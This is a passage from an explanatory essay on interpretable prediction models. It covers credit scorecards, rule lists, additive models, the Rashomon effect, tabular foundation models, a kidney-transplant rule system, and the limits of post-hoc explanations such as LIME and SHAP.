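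The prisoner data contain 48 possible yes-or-no factors, which allow about 170 billion five-line cards before the choice of intercept. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all by dividing them into groups. It calculates a bound on how good any card in a group could be, and discards the group if that bound is worse than the best card found so far. When no groups remain, the best card found is provably the best one for the data under the chosen limits. In 20 minutes, RiskSLIM did this for data sets on mammograms and mushrooms. For the prisoners, it showed that no card could improve on the objective value of its best card by more than 3.9%. If a provably best card still predicts badly, the lender knows that its limits on the card are too strict and that a longer search won't help.

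*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a much easier method called select, regress and round. The analyst selects a few factors, adding at each step the one that most improves the model. She then fits a logistic regression to those factors alone, scales the weights so that the largest is, say, 3, and rounds them. The lender's weights of 0.7, 1.4 and −0.35 would become 1.5, 3 and −0.75, and then 2, 3 and −1 if halves round up. After rounding, an earlier default would count one and a half times as much as a late payment, instead of twice as much.

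Such errors mattered little in their tests on 21 public data sets. Cards with weights from −3 to 3 came within one percentage point of the unrounded models' AUC. The recipe was also as accurate as SLIM, Ustun and Rudin's search method for yes-or-no decisions. Both were right 86% of the time on average, although SLIM hit a six-hour time limit on 14 of the data sets.

This seems to contradict Ustun and Rudin's warnings about rounding because the two teams measured different things. Jung and colleagues tested rankings and yes-or-no answers. In Ustun and Rudin's tests, scaling and rounding also largely preserved these, but harmed the predicted risks most. A lender that needs only a pass mark can probably use the easy recipe. If it wants to print a risk beside each total, it should search for the card directly or at least refit the risks after rounding. Ustun and Rudin found that refitting helps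 but cannot repair a poor ranking.

FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, searches quickly by building a model one factor at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each size. It then swaps single factors to find other models that fit almost as well. For each model, it tries about 20 multipliers and rounds the weights one by one, each time choosing the rounding that worsens the fit least. The risk table divides each total by the multiplier, as the lender's table does with a multiplier of 1/0.35, or about 2.9. A multiplier can make the steps between risks smaller than in RiskSLIM, which has no multiplier. Each RiskSLIM point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the possible risks jump from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%.

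FasterRisk finishes within minutes. On a set of loan data from FICO, RiskSLIM reached a 15-minute limit whenever the card had more than one factor. But FasterRisk cannot prove that no better card exists. It also produces many cards that predict about equally well, and the user must choose one. Two of its mammogram cards have test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859, yet for a 40-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other listed features, one card gives a 23% risk of cancer and the other gives 28%. Anyone can follow either card, but they can't tell from it why a hospital chose that card over the other.

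Newer methods change the objective of the search. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) presents a method that optimises a stand-in for the AUC. For lending, the method would compare every defaulter with every repayer. A pair adds no penalty if the defaulter has at least one more risk point than the repayer, a penalty of 1 if they tie, and 2 if the defaulter is a point behind. The method also limits the number of questions on the card, because one question about age can produce several lines. It had the best average AUC on three of four data sets. It did worse than simpler methods on the fourth, a bank's marketing records, perhaps because the search used a sample of only 300 customers.

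One of the resulting cards takes 2 points off a customer's total if the bank has no record of how it contacted him, and anyone who reads the card can ask why. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) instead search for the card that leads to the most useful decisions, weighing correct alarms against false ones.

### Rule lists and small trees

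A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits decides the case. A lender's list might look like this:

1. If the applicant has two or more late payments in the past two years, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if her oldest account is at least five years old, approve.
3. Otherwise, if she uses less than half of her credit limit, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The applicant from the first section, who has two late payments and a seven-year-old account, gets her answer from the first line. She needs no arithmetic and can see that the age of her account made no difference. On a scorecard, the account's age would have earned her points that partly offset the late payments.

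Long lists of rules are harder to read than they look, because each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier ones. Rule 3, for example, applies only to people with fewer than two late payments and no account that is at least five years old. To understand the twentieth rule, a reader must keep 19 earlier conditions in mind.

In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines which question comes next. A tree that is four questions deep has at most 15 questions and 16 end points, which fit on a page. An applicant answers no more than four questions to reach her result, and she can follow the other branches to see what would have changed it.

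A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points. An applicant can follow her own path through the ten questions, but she can't take in the whole tree or easily check whether it treats similar people alike. If a lender shows her only that path, it explains her result but doesn't give her a model she can read.

### Additive models

A scorecard divides a fact such as age into a few bands, while a generalised additive model uses a curve for each fact and adds up the heights of the curves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts both among the easiest models to comprehend, because each fact contributes separately. A borrower could find the age of her oldest account along the bottom of a graph and read off how much it adds to her score.

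A data scientist who writes on the forum LessWrong as abstractapplic uses a fictional card game to demonstrate a version that multiplies odds. A deck starts with odds of about 1 to 1 of winning. The graphs show that having two cards called Angels multiplies the odds by 1.12, and having four Battalions multiplies them by 0.97. If these were the only graphs, the odds would be 1 × 1.12 × 0.97 = 1.09 to 1, or a 52% chance of winning. The graphs contain the complete rule, so they are not post-hoc explanations.

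The explainable boosting machine, included in Microsoft's InterpretML software, is a well-known model of this kind. It builds thousands of tiny decision trees that each use only one fact, so the trees for each fact add up to one curve. In a neural additive model, a small neural network produces each curve. In both cases the reader can ignore the trees or networks, because the curves show their exact output for every value.

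Readers can also spot faults in a curve. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) found that a neural additive model trained on FICO's loan data broke common-sense rules about recent missed payments, which should never make a borrower look safer. Such a fault could go unnoticed in an ordinary neural network.

Separate curves cannot show effects that depend on a combination of facts. In the card game, Pirates are bad without Swords, Swords are very bad without Pirates, and many of both are very good. The model needs a joint graph to show how two such facts interact. With 23 facts there are 253 possible pairs, and explainable boosting machines can include some of them. Each joint graph makes the model harder to follow, and a graph of three or more facts is hard to draw.

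Even without pairs, an additive model can be too long to check by hand. FICO's data describe each applicant with 23 facts. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) uses a "white-box" model that divides these facts into bands, giving it 165 yes-or-no inputs. A borrower could read the part about late payments, but recomputing her score would be tedious. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) groups the facts in such data into smaller scores and suggests using RiskSLIM to turn the weights into whole numbers.

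### Why "tree-based" and "vector" do not mean readable

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, are usually too large for a person to read, although people sometimes call any model built from decision trees readable. They combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. The random forests that Jung and colleagues used for comparison had 1,000 trees each. If every tree were only four questions deep, an applicant would have to answer up to 4,000 questions and combine 1,000 results. The forest could have 16,000 end points, compared with 16 for a single tree of that depth. Following one tree would tell her almost nothing about her score, because the score also depends on the other 999. Explainable boosting machines are readable only because each of their main trees uses a single fact.

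Vector methods, which represent people or texts as lists of numbers, vary just as much in how readable they are. The support vector machine is a common example. In its simplest form, it separates likely defaulters from likely repayers with a straight boundary, and its score is a weighted sum of facts about the borrower. If all but a few of the weights are zero, the lender can print this sparse linear rule as a scorecard.

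With a curved boundary, the machine usually has no short list of weights at all. It keeps some of the past borrowers it learned from and compares each new applicant with them:

score = b + Σ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

Here x is the applicant's list of numbers, xᵢ is the same list for a stored borrower, and K measures how similar the two are. The number aᵢ sets how strongly that borrower raises or lowers the score, and b is a constant. If the model stores 2,000 borrowers, the applicant must calculate 2,000 similarities. She can't look up how much a late payment would lower her score, because that depends on which stored borrowers it makes her resemble. To let her check the sum, the lender would also have to show her other people's data.

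Rudin and Ustun class support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees as black boxes, along with neural networks. We also can't tell from the label "vector method" whether a person can read a text similarity model or the matrix factorisation behind Community Notes.

### Cards with hidden scores inside

To read a card, a person must understand the facts that go into it. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital to build a six-line card that predicts seizures in intensive care from recordings of brain activity. The addition is easy, but one line depends on whether the recording shows "brief rhythmic discharges", which neurologists need extensive training to recognise. Neurologists can read the card, but a patient's family could check only the addition and the line about earlier seizures.

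In lending, an input may itself be a score. One of FasterRisk's cards for FICO's loan data has seven lines, and two of them use a number called ExternalRiskEstimate. *Text Serialization and Their Relationship with the Conventional Paradigms* (2024) lists this number first among the data's 23 facts. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* describes the first fact as a consolidated version of risk markers, which means that it already combines other information.

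The card gives 2 risk points if this number is 78 or lower and another 2 if it is 70 or lower. An applicant whose number is 65 and who has no other points has a total of 4 and a 59% risk of default. If her number were 80, she would have no points and a 26% risk. She can check the addition in seconds, but to find out why her number is 65 she would need to see the model that produced it.

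## How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

A readable model is usually only slightly less accurate than a deep network when it works from a table of meaningful facts and the outcome is hard to predict, as with loan defaults. On other tables the gap can be much larger, and on raw text, images and sound a readable model hardly works at all.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tables of meaningful facts. On such data, she found little difference between complex models, such as neural networks and boosted trees, and simple ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists. She came to this view while predicting electrical failures in New York City, where the algorithms she tried on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. Using readable models helped more than changing the algorithm, because they revealed faults in the data that her team could correct.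 In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin adds that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many problems with noisy outcomes, and that they cannot do so.

### Why noise may favour simple models

Rudin's explanation is that many different models often predict the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is close to that of the best one:

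Rashomon set = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ

F is the set of models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to four questions deep, and θ is how far a model's error rate may exceed the best model's. If the best tree misclassifies 30% of borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies 31% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

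Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large set of about equally accurate models probably contains a simple one. For example, a wiggly curve might relate the age of a borrower's account to her risk of default. If many small changes to the curve barely reduce accuracy, one of the resulting curves is probably smooth enough to turn into a few lines of points. This argument holds only if simple models can come close to complex ones in accuracy. On 52 public data sets, the researchers allowed increasingly deep trees or increasingly flexible curves. Each time, the best model's error on the training data fell at first and then levelled off.

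Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why Rashomon sets are often large. Their explanation starts with noise, meaning chance in the outcome. For example, two borrowers may have identical files, but one loses her job and defaults.

Random noise in outcomes makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of borrowers, and chance then reverses the outcomes of a random 20% of all borrowers. Its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its errors, which is error rate × (1 − error rate), rises from 0.09 to 0.192.

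Higher variance means that a model can look much better on the training data than it really is. The paper proves that, with probability 1 − δ, every truly good model satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) ln(R/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(R/δ)).

Here n is the number of borrowers in the training data, R is the number of truly good models, and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 borrowers, 1,100 good models and δ = 5%, the noise in the example raises the limit on the gap from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points.

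An analyst who tests her model on new borrowers will notice this gap between its accuracy on the training data and on new cases, and will switch to simpler models, which are less likely to fit chance patterns. Semenova and colleagues simulated this choice with an automatic procedure on four real data sets. The more noise they added to the data, the shallower the decision trees the procedure picked.

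A larger share of simple models than of complex ones predict well. Each extra level of questions in a decision tree multiplies the number of possible trees, and most of the new trees predict badly. The team confirmed this pattern on 19 data sets, using trees one to seven questions deep and linear models with one to four factors. Because so many of the simpler models predict well, the analyst has a fair chance of finding an even simpler one that is about as accurate.

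This argument has a gap, because the Rashomon ratio compares simple models only with the best model of the same kind. Most shallow trees could be nearly as good as the best shallow tree while all of them are less accurate than a neural network. Only the analyst's test rules this out, by showing that simpler models did at least as well as the complex ones she began with. She must repeat it whenever a better kind of complex model appears. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than proofs.

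The effect also has a drawback for the people being scored, because models with equal overall accuracy can make different predictions for the same person, as the two mammogram cards in the previous section did. On most of the data sets, these differences grew as the team added noise. A lender may find a readable model in the set, but some of the applicants it turns down using that model would have passed under another equally accurate one.

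*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out an exception. A simple model that imitates a finished black box generally does lose accuracy, because it has to match the black box's noise-free outputs instead of real outcomes.

### Early evidence for the claim

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, the crime-risk score, on about 7,200 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 65.4% of cases. A linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct in 66.8%. A support vector machine with a curved boundary, which used seven facts about each defendant, did no better, at 65.2%.

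Rudin describes a list of three rules that has similar error rates to COMPAS on data from the same county. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, was a much broader test. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, covering a child's birth to age nine. The teams could use any method, including neural networks, to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression with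 four variables predicted the outcomes almost as well as the best entries did.

In 2018, FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default from the company's loan data, and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the readable models and the black boxes performed equally well. Entrants chose which kind of black box to build, so the contest did not specifically test neural networks.

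These results fit the argument from noise, since people's futures are hard to predict. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Dressel and Farid did not test a neural network against it. Their study shows that a model using two facts could match the secret score courts were using, but a better complex model might have beaten both. All of these comparisons also predate the networks that now perform best on tabular data.

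### What pretrained networks changed

Until about 2022, boosted trees usually predicted better than neural networks on tabular data and needed less tuning, as Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) recount in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. Boosted trees are also black boxes. They add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

TabPFN was the first of a new kind of neural network for tables, which researchers call tabular foundation models. Its developers train it once, on a very large number of artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random web of causes and effects, generates rows of data from it and picks one column as the outcome, which the network is trained to predict. A lender can then give the network data on past borrowers, including their outcomes, and data on new applicants. The network predicts the applicants' outcomes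 in one pass, without further training.

The models could soon handle larger tables. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) notes that the second version of TabPFN beat all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and that TabPFN-3 can use a million. These networks are far from readable, because an applicant's score can depend on every past borrower in the table, and the lender has no separate rule to publish.

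Public leaderboards rank prediction methods for tabular data by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Methods are compared in pairs, and the one with the lower error on a data set wins. A lead of 400 points means an expected win on about 91% of data sets (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings of 41 methods on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 data sets. The outcome is a category in some data sets, such as whether a borrower defaults, and a number in others, such as a price.

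| Best entry of each kind | Predicting a category (98 data sets) | Predicting a number (44 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,405 | 1,498 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| Random forest | 962 | 924 |
| Linear model | 949 | 793 |

When the outcome is a category, these ratings mean that Kumo-Tabular should beat the linear model on about 93% of data sets and CatBoost on about 80%. The linear model is rated almost the same as the random forest, so a model can be too large to read and still predict little better than a weighted sum.

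Elo counts wins but ignores their size. The leaderboard also shows that, for predicting categories, the best method on each data set made on average 31% less error than the linear model, 21% less than CatBoost and 10% less than Kumo-Tabular. If a linear model has an AUC of 0.75, removing 31% of the 0.25 gap to a perfect score would raise its AUC to about 0.83.

On another leaderboard, the best neural network's lead over the best linear model grew from 650 Elo points in 2025 to 850 by October 2026, although Elo ratings also depend on which other methods take part. *TabArena* (2025) rated the best network at 1,569, the best boosted trees at 1,532 and the best linear model at 919. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reported ratings of 1,883 for the best network and 1,033 for the best linear model.

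Rudin could fairly object that BeyondArena's 41 methods include none of the readable models she recommends. She considers linear models too simple. They require the risk of reoffending, for example, to change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas she would expect it to fall and then level off. An additive model can fit that curve, so additive models probably lose less accuracy than the leaderboard suggests. A five-line scorecard may lose more, because it is more restricted than a linear model.

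Credit data are a fairer test of her claim, because loan defaults are very noisy. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3, a deep network, had the best average AUC, 0.764, and CatBoost was the best of the older methods with 0.750. This means that, out of every hundred pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the network ranked about 1.4 more correctly. In Alcarva's data from a single lender, the difference between a neural network and logistic regression was larger, at about six pairs per hundred.

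The team also repeated the test on nine of the data sets after cutting each to 750 past borrowers. If the argument from noise is right, complex models should lose their advantage here, because overfitting is a serious danger with so few cases. CatBoost did lose nearly all of its advantage, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.673 for logistic regression. But TabPFN-3 reached 0.700, probably because its training on artificial tables helped it avoid overfitting without being simple. The argument from noise does not account for complex models of this kind.

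Rudin's statement that neural networks cannot make a dent on noisy problems is therefore out of date, though their gain on loan data is small. Logistic regression was also still better at predicting the overall number of defaults. Its errors in the default rate averaged out to 0.08 percentage points over the 14 data sets, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in every one, by 1.42 points on average. A lender that only ranks applicants can ignore this underestimate, but one that sets money aside for losses would have to correct TabPFN-3's predictions first.

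### Fourteen kidneys in a thousand

A study of kidney transplants shows how a small loss of accuracy can affect people. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in the United States were never transplanted. The organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to patients down a ranked list, and the kidney deteriorates while the organisation waits for someone to accept. The organisation can depart from the list to place the kidney faster, but then it passes over patients who were ranked higher.

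Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to recommend which kidneys should leave the list. It predicts whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. The team used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to mid-2025, and kept 21,574 for the final test. Patients had accepted 65.5% of the test kidneys within 100 offers.

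The team treated leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list as twice as bad as removing one that would have gone to a patient on the list. If p is the chance of an early acceptance, the expected loss is 1 − p for keeping the kidney on the list and 0.5p for removing it. These are equal when p is 2/3, so a kidney should stay on the list if p is higher.

The readable part of the system is one decision tree and 80 rules that the team extracted from a random forest. For each rule, the team used separate data to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the share of matching kidneys that patients accept early. A rule makes a recommendation only if its whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. One rule covers kidneys with a very poor score on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a standard measure of donor risk, plus extensive scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval in the tree runs from 3% to 7%,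 so it recommends leaving the list. Another rule, for kidneys with a good index score but some scarring, makes no recommendation because its interval runs from 49% to 71%.

The tree and the forest rules agreed on 79.4% of the test kidneys. For another 14.2%, only one of them made a recommendation, and the system followed it. Readable rules therefore decided 93.5% of the kidneys. Experts would decide the remaining 6.5% in practice, but the test used XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, in their place.

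The team compared the system with XGBoost deciding about every kidney, and with several simpler models.

| Model | Right decisions per 1,000 kidneys |
|---|---|
| Donor index alone, calibrated | 739 |
| Logistic regression with five facts | 758 |
| Single decision tree | 788 |
| Readable rules, with XGBoost for the remaining 6.5% | 802 |
| XGBoost alone | 815 |

Before rounding, the rules were less accurate than XGBoost by 0.014, or 14 decisions per thousand, and the average cost of their decisions was 9.1% higher. XGBoost made the decisions about the unsettled kidneys in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the kidneys that the rules settled. Where the tree and the forest rules agreed, they were nearly as accurate as XGBoost, at 84.9% against 85.3%. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the two made a recommendation. The hospitals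 could therefore avoid most of this extra cost by also sending those kidneys to experts, if the experts do at least as well as XGBoost and have the time.

The figures for the two kinds of error imply that about 10 of the 14 extra mistakes are hard-to-place kidneys that the rules leave on the list. The other four or so are kidneys that the rules remove even though a patient on the list would have accepted them early. Patients at the front of the queue lose their turn when this happens, but they could at least read the rule and object to it. When a hard-to-place kidney stays on the list, a patient further down who might have received it before it spoiled misses out without ever knowing that it existed.

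Doctors had discarded 2,738 of the test kidneys that had an acceptable donor index. The rules would have sent 1,920 of these for quick placement and XGBoost 2,079, a difference of 159. If the same share held for all the records, the difference would be about 1,060 kidneys over six and a half years. Some of those would have gone to waste anyway, because quick placement does not always succeed.

However, a decision counts as "right" here if it matches what happened in the past, and doctors may have refused good kidneys. Readable rules let people look for such mistakes. The team asked an AI agent to compare the 113 rules that had settled cases with 20 medical papers and guidance documents. The agent advised keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite recommendation for eight. Six of those eight involve high creatinine, a sign in the blood that the donor's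 kidneys were working poorly. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can still do well after a transplant. Doctors have not yet checked the agent's advice, but some of XGBoost's extra accuracy may come from copying mistaken refusals.

The black box in this comparison was a boosted-tree model, and a pretrained network might have widened the gap. The 113 overlapping rules are also probably not readable in the way a scorecard is. A specialist can review them one at a time, and a patient could follow the few that applied to a particular kidney, but hardly anyone could keep the whole set in mind. The five-fact logistic regression is much closer to something the public could follow, but it makes 57 more mistakes per thousand than XGBoost. This is partly because it uses only five facts, whereas the tree models could use a set that the team built from 188 inputs.

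### Text, images and sound

Rudin agrees that neural networks dominate on raw images and language, and she does not extend her claim to those problems. They have little noise, in her sense of the word. However many times someone photographs a chair, the correct label is still "chair", so chance does not limit how accurate a complex model can become.

Noise is only part of the reason. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* notes that almost any method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, although those images are not noisy either. MNIST's makers scaled and centred every digit, so a dark pixel in a particular place carries some information, whereas in an ordinary photograph it carries almost none. In Rudin's words, "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". A scorecard for recognising chairs could give two points if pixel 4,817 is dark, but the same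 chair would get a different score if the photographer stepped to the left.

Sound has the same problem. A recording of speech may contain 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, and no single measurement identifies a word. Words in a text do have meaning individually, but their contribution depends on the words around them. A rule that gives an essay points for the word "evidence" would reward "there is no evidence for this" as much as a well-supported argument. A neural network can combine such inputs into larger patterns over many layers, but this also makes its calculation impossible for a person to follow.

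Rudin describes a partial solution for images. Her colleagues gave a neural network an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network matches the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals. A birdwatcher can see which examples the network used and how much each one added to the total. But the network still calculates the similarities through its many layers, so she cannot check why two throats get a high similarity score.

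The kidney rules avoid this problem because they do not use images. They can treat scarring as a single fact only because a pathologist has already examined a slice of the kidney under a microscope and recorded the scarring as a percentage.

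## Can an explanation added to a neural network do the job instead?

A borrower can learn something true and useful about a neural network's score from a post-hoc explanation, but many explanations don't let her work out how the score would change if her circumstances did. The most reliable kind answers one narrow question, and anyone who can rerun the network can check the answer.

### Three kinds of explanation

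LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the black box around a single case. Suppose a network gives an applicant a 40% risk of default. LIME makes, say, a thousand copies of her file with random changes and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum of facts to the results, and the copies most like her real file count the most. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that LIME minimises as

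Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

Here f(x′) is the network's output for an altered file x′, and g(x′) is the simple stand-in's output. The weight π(x′) is larger when the altered file is closer to the real one, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many facts. The applicant might learn that each further late payment adds about five percentage points to the risk for people like her, but that figure could be badly wrong for someone with a very different file.

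SHAP divides the score among the facts. It uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on how to share the proceeds of a game among its players. The calculation starts from a baseline file, such as an average borrower's, and replaces its entries with the applicant's own, one at a time. Each replacement changes the score by some amount. Because that amount can depend on the order of the replacements, a fact's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

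φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of facts that leaves out fact i, and d is the number of facts. The term v(S) is the network's output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. An exact calculation for the 23 facts in FICO's loan data would need 2²³ (about 8.4 million) versions of the file, so for neural networks SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

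*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. The EU Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation for credit scores. A program can find the smallest change by testing altered versions of a person's file, starting with those closest to the original, until the decision changes. Somebody has to decide what counts as close, for example whether one fewer late payment is a smaller change than an account three years older. Several changes may also be equally small, which gives the lender the discretion that Langenbucher and Bauer criticise.

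### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a lender considers only whether an applicant has a steady job and an old account, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. It could use an all-or-nothing model, which gives 1 to people with both and 0 to everyone else, or a half-each model, which adds 0.5 for each.

| Applicant has | All-or-nothing model | Half-each model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
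| Steady job only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Old account only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has both the job and the account, and the baseline borrower has neither. In the all-or-nothing model, the first fact added changes nothing and the second raises the score by 1, so each fact's average over the two possible orders is 0.5. In the half-each model, each fact adds 0.5 in either order. SHAP therefore gives the applicant the same explanation under both models.

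If she then loses her job, the all-or-nothing model gives her 0 and the lender refuses her next application, while the half-each model gives her 0.5 and the lender approves it. The Shapley values were correct for both models, but they only divided up the score she had, so she could not use them to predict her new one. A counterfactual test would have distinguished the two models, because losing her job changes the decision in only one of them.

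The values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline borrower has an old account but no job, the job gets credit for the all-or-nothing model's whole score of 1 and the account gets none. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that how to define an absent fact is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values. An analyst can fill in absent facts with entries from borrowers in general, or only from borrowers who share the applicant's known facts. The two approaches agree in general only if the facts are statistically independent, and income, age and credit history are not.

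### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the network it describes must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the network in every case, it would itself be a complete, readable model, and the lender could use it instead of the network. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and Rudin thinks people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the network.

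Even an explanation that predicts the network's output correctly may give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a crime-risk tool, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may not use race at all. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, a linear model fitted to the scores can give weight to race even if COMPAS does not. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" to avoid suggesting that they describe how the original tool calculates its scores.

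Other explanations leave out too much. Researchers often explain an image classifier with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result but doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Her logical argument works against explanations meant to describe the whole network, but it is weaker against narrower ones. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "With one fewer late payment, we would have approved you." That statement is much simpler than the network, yet it can be entirely true, and the lender can confirm it by running the network on the altered file. Experiments are needed to show whether the explanations in common use are true.

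### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate online study, the team showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

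Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how much the score changes with each additional late payment, whereas SHAP measures how much the late payments contribute to the score relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each follows from its own assumptions. To interpret a list of "main factors", a borrower would therefore have to know which assumptions produced it.

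Explanations can also change by chance from one run to the next. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which used only SHAP, the explanations differed by type of model even when the models made the same predictions. This need not be a fault in SHAP, because two models can reach the same result by different calculations. But two lenders could both refuse an applicant and truthfully give different reasons.

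### Explanations that hide the real reason

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could control the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. Both methods run the model on artificial files, which often look unlike those of real people. A model that can detect these files can score them without discriminating, yet still discriminate against real applicants.

The team built models that decided purely on race or sex, using data on American defendants, American communities and German borrowers. For most test cases, the explanations ranked a harmless factor as the most important. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. SHAP's values must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, which made the real reason harder to hide completely.

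This shows that a regulator should not accept a clean explanation as proof that a model is fair. It does not show that lenders cheat this way. A regulator who had the decisions on real applicants could still find the disparity by comparing groups. A lender could also cheat with a readable model by publishing one scorecard and using another, but any applicant who added up her points and got a total different from her score would have evidence against the lender.

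### Guessing what a change would do

Even honest explanations may not answer the question a borrower cares about most. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied explanation methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the facts add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each fact's share depends only on that fact's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

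Suppose a model uses only one fact, the age of an applicant's account. A new account scores 0.2, which serves as the baseline, and the applicant's six-year-old account scores 0.6. Completeness requires the account's share to be 0.4, the difference between the two scores. The share is the same whether the score keeps rising as the account ages or peaked at five years and has begun to fall, so she cannot learn from it whether waiting another year would help.

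The theorem extends this to any number of facts. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, the researchers prove that for any share and any behaviour near the applicant's file, some model has both. Suppose someone uses a rule to judge from the shares whether a score is rising or falling. If the rule recognises every rising score with a probability of at least 80%, then for some models with falling scores it is right at most 20% of the time. Guessing "rising" 80% of the time without looking at the shares would do equally well.

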